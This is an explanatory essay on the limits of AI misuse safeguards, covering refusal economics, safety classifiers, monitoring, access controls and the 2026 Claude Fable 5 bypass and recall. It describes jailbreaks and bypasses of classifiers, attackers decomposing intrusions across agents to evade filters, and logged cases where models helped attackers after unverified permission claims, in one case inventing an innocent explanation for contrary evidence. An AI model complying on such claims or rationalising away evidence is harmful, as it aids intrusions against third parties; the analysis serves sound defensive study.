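# Whether guardrails and regulation can anticipate every context of AI misuse

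## Why the same request can be legitimate or harmful

AI misuse is the use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computers or helping someone make a weapon. The companies that build these systems try to prevent misuse, and lawmakers have written rules against it, but a harmful request and a legitimate one can be identical. A security tester hired by a server's owner might type "find the weaknesses in this server" into an AI model, then report what she finds so the owner can repair it. Someone who wants to steal the server's data can type the same words.

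The tester and the burglar differ in context, the facts that make a request legitimate or not: who asks, with what authority, against what target and for what purpose. Only the tester has authorisation, which is permission from someone entitled to give it, here the server's owner. The six words don't show whether the person asking has authorisation, and if the tester or the burglar adds "I have the owner's permission", the model usually can't check.

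A task that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual-use. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that US regulations apply the term to goods with both commercial and military applications, while other writers apply it to any technology with good and bad uses. The broader sense is more relevant to misuse, and it covers much more than computer security. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, but someone who intends harm might need it too.

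The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing emails in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. A phishing email, which lures its reader into opening something dangerous, may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model drafting the email never receives. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful regardless of who asks for it or why.

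Developers usually respond with guardrails, which make an AI system refuse, alter or redirect behaviour they judge harmful. They can train the model to refuse a request to attack a server. They can also add a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks every incoming request, then rejects and logs the harmful ones. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests faces a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban.

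Other measures work without reading the request. A capability limit restricts what a system can do, whatever anyone asks. A model that never learned how to find flaws in servers cannot help either the burglar or the tester. An access limit restricts who may use a system, or which data, tools and accounts the system may reach. The developer might offer its best security model only to testers whose identity it has checked, or the server's owner might give the AI system a login that works only on that machine.

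### When to refuse

Suppose 1,000 people send the server request in the same words, and 950 of them are legitimate while 50 are not. A filter that uses only the text cannot distinguish between them. If it blocks the request, it turns away 950 honest users, and if it allows the request, the model helps 50 dishonest ones. Blocking half of the requests at random would stop about 475 honest users and 25 dishonest ones, which is the same proportion as before.

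In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to choose the best reply to all of them. The reply is then closer to a policy than to an individual decision, and any policy has drawbacks, because answering can help users who mean harm and refusing can fail those with legitimate reasons to ask.

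Let *p* be the share of requests that come from misusers, *H* the harm that follows from helping one misuser, and *C* the cost of refusing one honest user. Answering everybody costs *p* × *H* per request on average. Refusing everybody costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. Blocking is the better policy when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

or, rearranged, when *H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*. In the server example *p* is 0.05, and 0.95 divided by 0.05 is 19, so the filter should block only if helping one burglar does more than 19 times as much damage as refusing one tester.

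The threshold for blocking a request changes quickly with *p*, the share of users who are malicious. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, blocking is justified only when the harm from a malicious user is more than 999 times the loss to a legitimate user who is blocked. If one in a million is malicious, the ratio is 999,999. Some harms are large enough to exceed even that, and Anthropic tells Claude to decline certain tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. It also says that other tasks are fine even when most of the people asking intend harm. This is consistent with the rule, since when *p* is 0.8, blocking is wrong unless the harm exceeds a quarter of the loss.

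Estimating the values in the formula is harder than deriving it. *H* should count only the harm that a refusal would prevent, and a burglar whom one model turns away can try another. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports tests by the company Scale AI with 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model tested stayed under 16%. Where a freely available model would give the same help, a closed model's refusal prevents less harm. *C* is not negligible either. Oathout and colleagues say that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a model failure. A tester who gets no help may leave open a weakness that a burglar could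 exploit.

### Answering in part

The rule assumes that a model either helps or refuses. Training on that assumption has produced some odd behaviour, because the model has to guess intent from wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested o3, an OpenAI model trained to comply or refuse according to apparent intent. They worded a question about igniting fireworks electrically in two ways, asking for the same figures each time. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

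These OpenAI researchers propose judging the answer instead of the person asking. During training, each reply gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A dangerous reply receives no reward however useful it is, so the model learns to give whatever help fits within the safety policy. The researchers compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training, using roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on plainly benign and plainly malicious prompts about the same.

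In the thousand-request example, giving partial answers can do less harm than either answering every request or refusing them all. Suppose refusing an honest user counts as 1 unit of harm and fully helping a burglar counts as 30. Answering all 1,000 requests then does 1,500 units of harm, and refusing them all does 950. If a limited answer gives burglars a tenth of the harmful help and counts as 0.4 units of harm to each honest user, the total falls to 530, with 150 from helping burglars and 380 from withholding help from honest users. Honest users still lose some help. When OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the new training, received the fireworks question, it withheld the figures and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, which is less than a licensed professional was asking for.

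There is evidence against assuming that a limited answer does only a tenth of the harm. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts they had written, each wording one task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious way. They scored each reply for helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gave unsafe replies zero. On the ambiguous prompts the models averaged 0.48. Much of the loss came from unsafe replies. General replies were often among them, since an overview can still expose a weak point or a useful mechanism. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and answered it concretely did much better. For the server, that might mean explaining how an owner secures such a machine.

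A language model graded those replies, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The prompts differ in how they frame the user's purpose, so the test measures how models respond to intent that shows in the wording. This is a larger limitation, because a burglar has no reason to reveal his intent.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Outside the thought experiment, requests do differ in wording, and a safety classifier can learn something from the differences. But because misuse is rare, even a filter that sounds very accurate can block far more honest requests than malicious ones. If 100 requests in a million are malicious, a filter that catches 95% of misuse and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else will stop 95 malicious requests and miss five (false negatives). It will also block 9,999 of the 999,900 honest requests (false positives), so fewer than one in 100 of the requests it blocks will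 be malicious.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The filter is still useful under the blocking rule. Before filtering, one request in 10,000 is malicious, so blocking everything makes sense only if answering a malicious request does more than 9,999 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. Among the requests that the filter flags, 95 are malicious and 9,999 are not, so the required ratio drops to about 105. Real help towards a biological weapon is easily harmful enough to exceed that ratio, but help in finding a flaw in a hobbyist's web server may well not be. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one field and too high in another.

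Published error rates suggest that the example is plausible. Wybitul cites a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system from Anthropic. At that rate, a million requests would produce about 5,000 mistaken refusals. Developers can lower the number by making the filter less strict, but more misuse then gets through. To reduce both errors at once, they need better evidence, and past a certain point they can't get it from the text of a single request.

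### Which safeguards need to infer intent

The main kinds of safeguard differ in how much they depend on that missing evidence. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds on three levels. The table adds a last column to this classification, showing whether each kind has to infer what a user intends.

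| Safeguard | Level | What it involves | Need to infer intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data filtering | Model | The developer removes dangerous material before the model learns from it | None |
| Post-training techniques | Model | The developer trains the model to refuse or to limit its answers | High for refusals, lower for limits on the answer |
| Monitoring | Deployment | Classifiers and staff review requests, answers and accounts | High, but a whole account offers more evidence than one request |
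| Access control | Deployment | The developer decides who may use a model or a feature | Lower, since checks on the user replace part of the guess |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Governance | Testers measure what a model can do before release | None |

Data filtering limits what a model can do. *Position* (2026) explains that a model cannot supply information that was absent from its original training unless someone teaches it the information later or includes it in the prompt. This limit applies no matter who is asking, so it hinders legitimate users as well as malicious ones. Finding a flaw in a server takes largely the same knowledge as repairing it, so a developer can hardly remove the ability to find flaws and keep the ability to repair them.

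Safety training teaches a model to respond to context, but Wybitul points out that users supply that context and can invent it. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, avoids this weakness because it ignores context. However, many unlearning methods hide the knowledge without deleting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that it is far easier to judge an account after hundreds of queries than to judge each query as it arrives, partly because the attack may have happened by then and can be examined. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service, in public beta since November 2026, that flags misuse spread across many requests while keeping the customer's conversations in the customer's own cloud. However, a pattern becomes visible only after the model has answered some of the requests that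 form it.

Access control uses evidence from outside the conversation. Under Wybitul's proposal, a system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and open each category of knowledge to users with a suitable credential, such as a biosafety certificate. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described authorisation schemes for dual-use capabilities as hypothetical, but two years later GovAI listed access control among current practices. A credential makes misuse less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it is evidence about the user rather than about each request.

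Evaluation before release measures how much harm the model could do if misused, which is the *H* in the blocking rule. Developers can use the result to decide how strict the other safeguards need to be, but it does not distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones.

### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about where safety should mainly come from. Some want better guardrails in layers because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) argues, every current technique is flawed but several together protect much better than one. Layers help most when they fail on different requests, but two filters that read the same short request tend to fail together.

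Others want laws or contracts to state precisely which purposes are forbidden, so that whoever breaks the rules is held responsible even if the model complied.

Supporters of enforced limits on capability and access would make some abilities unavailable or restrict them to certain people. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect such restrictions to become more necessary as systems grow more capable.

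Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence where the harm would occur. Email scanners can catch phishing whoever wrote it, and by the same logic, server owners can patch vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, accepts that many safeguards belong outside the model but objects to any blanket rule about where they should go.

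## Attackers who told the AI they had permission

An attacker who wants help breaking into a server can tell an AI model that the owner has agreed to it. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published a study of attackers who made such claims, usually successfully. The researchers used prompt logs, which record what a user typed and what the model did, from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

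### The Talos logs

The attackers used AI to write malicious software, run criminal schemes on a larger scale and find flaws in other people's systems. One, whom Talos judged a novice-to-intermediate programmer, turned public research on a known software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and other credentials. The target list held 9,180 internet hosts, and the stolen files came from 54 of them. Another attacker built a chatbot to trick people out of cryptocurrency. Skilled attackers got far more out of the models than beginners, who often ended up with tools they could not improve.

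Guardrails gave little protection. Talos found in the logs that most of the time the user said something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated trickery.

One beginner asked an AI model for a tool to flood websites with traffic, claiming it was to test a home network's defences. The model asked about the targets and then wrote the tool. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, which the user described as virtual machines. The model objected repeatedly from then on, but it had already delivered the basic tool.

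In another case, the model accepted the user's claim despite having evidence against it. The user wanted to send "account update" emails to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model first pointed out that many recipients were customers of a different company and had never signed up to the sender's site. The user replied that the addresses belonged to the site's members, who had once numbered about 50 million. The model then reversed its assessment and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies.

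Some refusals were firmer. When one user asked for a test of a company's systems, the model required a written scope of work or the address of a bug bounty programme, under which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. The refusals were inconsistent, however. In one conversation, the model asked a Portuguese-speaking user for written authorisation, while in others it went on to password attacks after a remark such as "my own server". A third user failed to persuade a model with guardrails and switched to one without them, which did the work.

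Talos describes its collection as significant but does not give its size or count how often a claim of permission worked, so "usually" is the researchers' impression and not a measured rate. The sample also includes only attackers careless enough to leave their logs exposed. More careful attackers may be better at persuading a model, or may avoid commercial models altogether. People who gave up after a first refusal probably left less evidence. The logs are good evidence that an unsupported claim of permission can work across several products, but we cannot use them to estimate what share of attackers the guardrails stopped.

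The same collection included people who were probably telling the truth. One researcher gave the model a file listing which hosts a private bug bounty programme allowed people to test, which it excluded and what it paid for each type of flaw. The model cooperated, and the work produced more than 40 findings. Talos considered this researcher legitimate, but an intruder could have written a similar file. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, though he acknowledged that the models have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

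### Anthropic's account of misuse

AI companies see misuse through their customers' accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that had used Claude to carry out attacks with considerable autonomy. Ten months later, the company reported that this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone.

That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: computer intrusions, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report, like the Talos logs, is not a random sample.

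In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The activist then combined the stolen records with data from older breaches and published a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's paid account.

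In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and took different political sides in different places. Few real readers seem to have engaged with them.

Anthropic found such operations through automated systems that look for signs of planning and drafting, investigators who follow up leads, and tips from outsiders. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, helped Anthropic find an account producing pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic.

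All the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic notes that Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. These safeguards may well explain why the two models rarely appear, but other misuse of them may have gone undetected, and attackers have little reason to use a more restricted model when a less restricted one can do the job.

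### Why a better model would not know

The next generation of models may correct some, but not all, of the failures Talos found. A more capable model might have noticed that televisions are not virtual machines, or stuck to its objection to the email scheme. In both cases, the user's story conflicted with facts already in the conversation.

However, a story can be false without conflicting with anything the model has seen. If a user says that a server's owner has agreed to a test, the model usually has only the user's word for it, because any contract is outside the conversation. A more intelligent model can reason better from the evidence it has, but it still can't confirm that the owner agreed.

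Probability theory makes the point more exact. The odds that a user is authorised, after the user claims permission, are

odds before the claim × (share of authorised users who make the claim) / (share of unauthorised users who make it).

Suppose 60% of authorised testers say they have permission and 20% of intruders falsely say the same. The ratio of these shares is 3, so the claim triples the odds that the user is authorised, and a model is right to give it some weight. Once intruders learn that the claim works, they can all make it. If they do, the ratio falls to 0.6, and the claim becomes slight evidence that the user is an intruder. If every tester makes the claim as well, the ratio is 1 and the claim carries no information. A more capable model could estimate these shares more accurately, but the claim would still provide no evidence beyond their ratio.

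A model could better distinguish testers from intruders if it asked for evidence that is harder for an intruder to produce. For instance, it could ask the user to place a particular file on the server, but this would prove control of the machine, not ownership, and an intruder who had already broken in could do it too. A developer could also verify contracts directly with the owners. This would be an access limit, because someone outside the conversation would check who may use the system and for what. Giving the model access to a company's contracts and email would also supply some context, but it would conflict with least privilege, the security principle that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, and would create a new store of private data for attackers to steal.

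Narayanan and Kapoor were the first to state this argument clearly, in a March 2024 essay for AI Snake Oil. They distinguish the problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's guardrails and which they consider potentially fixable. The missing context is more fundamental, because a person who asks for a persuasive email and then uses it for fraud has not breached any guardrail. The two problems coexist. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots and obtained feasible attack plans, according to its *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November.

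The essay does not dismiss training models to refuse, but it proposes moving the main defences elsewhere and using testing before release as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. It admits that this leaves responsibility unclear. Developers who guaranteed that a model was safe could be liable if the guarantee failed, but without a guarantee it is much harder to decide who should pay for the harm.

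They have since developed the argument into a policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warned that making models useless for finding software flaws would deprive defenders of a tool, while determined attackers could train their own. In a later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they concede that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. Because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, the two would use that time to strengthen hospitals, schools, power grids and other poorly defended targets.

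Anthropic's cases give this policy some support. None of the cyber operations relied on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials, phishing and unpatched devices, all of which have known remedies. But Anthropic also found that AI had cut the labour each attack requires, so that one person could handle dozens of victims in parallel and organisations once not worth the effort became attractive targets. Those organisations now need defences too, and many are slow to build them. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees that policy should address the downstream effects of misuse. He is less hopeful about the balance between attackers and defenders, which he thinks favours attackers now and may do so for some time.

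### Harmless parts and the limits of filters

A model may lack facts about the rest of a project as well as about the user or the target. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model that refuses to write anything false. A propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

Cisco Talos found the same difficulty in a framework called Hephaestus, which ran intrusions with no human action along the way. It divided the work among more than a dozen agents, AI systems that take actions as well as producing text, and none was given the whole objective. The operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found little or no sign that guardrails had intervened. Security teams use similar tools legitimately, so a filter strict enough to block each part of an attack would also block much ordinary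 work. A filter that judges requests one at a time never examines the attack as a whole.

A theorem from 2025 sets a different kind of limit on filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. They make these assumptions:

- The filter's designers can send the model test prompts, but the filter has no full access to the model's internal workings.
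- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Otherwise its owner could use the filter in place of the model.
- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve.

Under these assumptions, for some models, no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. A companion result on filters that read the model's answers shows that harmful answers can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model, when neither side can measure the harm directly.

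The theorem proves only that such models exist, not that filters fail on the models people use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they respond that security flaws have looked contrived before. They cite a 2016 attack that used a supposedly theoretical weakness to steal more than $60 million in cryptocurrency. Their argument is a fair warning against promising that an external filter will catch everything, but it gives no reason to expect a particular filter to miss a particular share of attacks.

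Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model because external filters cannot reliably supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor, starting from a different problem, would move most of the defence away from the model. The server example supports the second view. If two requests are identical, neither a filter with unlimited computing power nor a model with excellent judgment could tell from them which sender had the owner's consent.

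### Monitoring after the fact

One reply is that a developer can recover much of the context a single message lacks by examining a whole account or comparing many accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor favour judging accounts rather than single queries, and add that the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people.

Monitoring works well when a user's conduct contradicts their story. A security tester normally has a client and a defined target, so an account that attacks 42 political and media organisations does not look like a tester's. The 70 fake news sites appeared independent, but their shared hosting led Anthropic's investigators to one account. In Bangladesh, the company linked 29 accounts to one person producing fake political news. Investigators could not have found either network from a single request for an article.

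It is less useful when the conduct is consistent with both explanations. Talos had 64 sessions from the Portuguese-speaking user, including more than 500 commands issued by the model. Some evidence, such as test spreadsheets and a report bearing a security company's name, suggested genuine consultancy work, while other evidence suggested the opposite. The researchers say it is generally difficult in such cases to tell whether a user really has a client. If specialists cannot settle the question with complete logs, an automated monitor is unlikely to do so. A small intrusion into one server by somebody who claims to own it may never look suspicious.

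Delay matters more for some harms than others. The fake news network was publishing by 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations disrupted from December onwards, so the sites ran for well over two months. They had hardly any readers, so Anthropic could still reasonably say it had acted early. Computer intrusions leave much less time to respond. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They also used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning an account after that can protect the next victim but does not recover data already stolen.

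Stolen keys weaken monitoring in another way, because the attacker's activity appears under the legitimate customer's name. A developer can learn more from an account's history than from a single request, but here the customer's record of good behaviour makes the attacker's requests look legitimate. The developer also can't monitor anyone who moves to an open-weight model on a private machine, as one of the attackers in the Talos logs might have done after a refusal.

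Monitoring for misuse also exposes honest users' data. As Rescorla points out, using a hosted model means sending data to its provider and trusting the provider not to misuse it. Anthropic's investigations show how much such data can reveal. In one espionage case, the company identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and learned that one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. A monitor has to examine accounts before anyone knows which ones belong to spies, and a security tester's account may contain a client's source code, passwords and unrepaired flaws. Anthropic's newer enterprise service, which leaves conversations in the customer's own cloud, reduces this exposure for companies that use it. Longer records and closer human review would give investigators more context but would also expose more of what honest customers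 have written.

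## Claude Fable 5: cybersecurity filters, recall and return

Monitoring mostly catches misuse after a model has already helped with some of it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a model so skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to prevent it from helping with misuse in the first place. It therefore released two versions. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone and had new safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, available only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

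### The fallback to a weaker model

When the classifiers flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers in place of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice of the switch. Anthropic set up this fallback for cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation. It argued that an answer from Opus is much better for the user than a refusal.

In the blocking rule, the fallback lowers *C*, the loss from refusing an honest user, because the user still gets an answer. How much the user loses depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5. In a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 wrote a complete exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. When the task was to reproduce a known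 flaw from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. A user flagged by the classifiers therefore loses most of the model's ability to write exploits but little of its ability to reproduce known flaws.

Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, but this is true only as long as the classifiers intervene. Fable still has all of Mythos's abilities, and the fallback is a guardrail that restricts access to them.

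At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. The figure covers every intervention, whether justified or mistaken, so it is not a false positive rate. It also averages over people who use Fable for very different work. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 sessions involve security work, and the classifiers intervene in 40 sessions, 30 of which involve security work. The average is 4%, but 60% of the security sessions lose the better model.

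### How the classifiers work

The cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads Claude's internal numerical activity as it processes text, screens all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks it. The filter uses both results to determine whether to block.

Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated, giving more weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In a test of exploit writing, the resulting safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. By then the classifiers had far more evidence than a single request would provide.

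Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it.

### Testing before the release

The *System Card* reports that outside testers made about 100,000 attempts to get past the safeguards in a public competition. Anthropic equates this to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. The testers found only two jailbreaks that worked on a particular task and no universal jailbreak, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private competition succeeded. Anthropic also built an automated attacker, which completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

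The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about offensive hacking. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

None of these results gives a reliable estimate of how long a determined attacker would need. The Institute warned that it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so the time it took does not measure the strength of the safeguards. Participants in the public competition attacked similar but not identical safeguards on Opus 4.8, and the rules barred highly automated methods. Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts and said some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

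The tests also don't account for who is asking. The model failed whenever it completed a listed task, such as exploiting a flaw. Authorised testers do this work for a living, and a filter with a perfect score would block all of them.

### Four categories of request

After Fable's return in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use. The table gives two examples of each.

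| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attempting to break into a system to assess its security); developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
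| Benign use | Fixing flaws that someone has already identified; analysing security logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic writes of high-risk dual use that "what separates the legitimate case from the harmful one is context". The classifiers can't establish who is doing the work or with what authorisation, so Anthropic chose to block the whole category. If someone asks Fable to break into a server, Opus 4.8 answers instead, whether the person is a hired tester or an attacker.

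The prohibited category also contains some legitimate work, so the policy restricts some honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software and copying data out of a network to find out whether an attacker could. It prohibits both because they could do great harm and are common in real attacks. It judges that, across the category, attackers gain far more than defenders.

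Anthropic wants Fable to find a software flaw if other companies' widely available models could find it too, because defenders can then repair it and attackers gain little, but to block the search if only Fable could succeed. This rule follows from counting in *H* only the harm that a refusal would prevent. It is hard to apply because a request to check a program for flaws reads the same whether the program contains an obvious mistake or one that only a leading expert would notice. The difference may become apparent only after the model has done much of the work.

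### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

Widening the filter's margin stops more malicious requests but also blocks more honest ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security requests are malicious. With a narrow margin, the filter blocks 90 of the malicious requests and 300 of the 9,900 honest ones, or about three honest requests for each malicious one. With a wide margin, it blocks 97 malicious requests and 1,000 honest ones. The wider margin stops seven more malicious requests and blocks 700 more honest ones, so it is worthwhile only if helping one attacker does more than 100 times as much harm as blocking one honest user. Each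 further widening tends to block more honest requests for each malicious one it stops, because the remaining requests look more and more innocent. Moving the boundary also gives the filter no information about who is asking.

The margin can also limit the harm from small failures. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter may reach only tasks that were probably harmless anyway, while the dangerous ones remain blocked. Anthropic later relied on this argument when the government took the model's first publicised bypass much more seriously than the company did.

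### The recall

Researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The reported reason was the bypassing of safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). *US bans Anthropic from exporting most advanced AI systems to other countries*, in The Jerusalem Post, reported that the government did not give Anthropic specific details of its concern.

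The order used export controls, which normally restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. It also applied to foreigners inside the United States and would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Egan (2026), who formerly advised the State Department and the National Security Council on law, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

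Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, which Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

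### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The company concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

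The administration said it was worried that hostile actors could bypass the guardrails, and it also objected to Anthropic's response. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different things, since a company can respond badly even to a minor bypass.

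Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrower question of what the bypass revealed. If weaker models could produce the same results, an attacker gained little by getting them from Fable. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial reason to want its products back on sale. The comparison also concerns the software flaws described in Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have found in other software.

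The government had to act before most of this evidence existed. On 12 June it knew that outsiders had got past the safeguards of a model with exceptional hacking skills, but not how far the technique would extend. This uncertainty could justify a short pause, even if the bypass later proved harmless. The case for applying the pause by nationality is weaker, since a bypass works equally well for an American.

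Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In July, many users complained that Fable had become less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, an outside benchmarking company found that the model had not changed, but the classifier was passing its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

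### An access rule that Anthropic could not apply selectively

The government's order limited who could use Fable, so nobody had to judge requests or infer users' intentions. But it required Anthropic to know which users were foreigners, and Anthropic didn't. A company without that information can obey only by excluding everyone, so the order took Fable away from Americans as well.

A developer needs to know who its users are to apply a more selective rule. Mythos users belonged to organisations that Anthropic had approved, so the government could name the ones it would allow back. Fable was open to the public, so there was no list of approved organisations to choose from. Anthropic could have collected proof of nationality from Fable's users in advance, but that would have meant holding identity documents for a very large number of people, nearly all of them honest.

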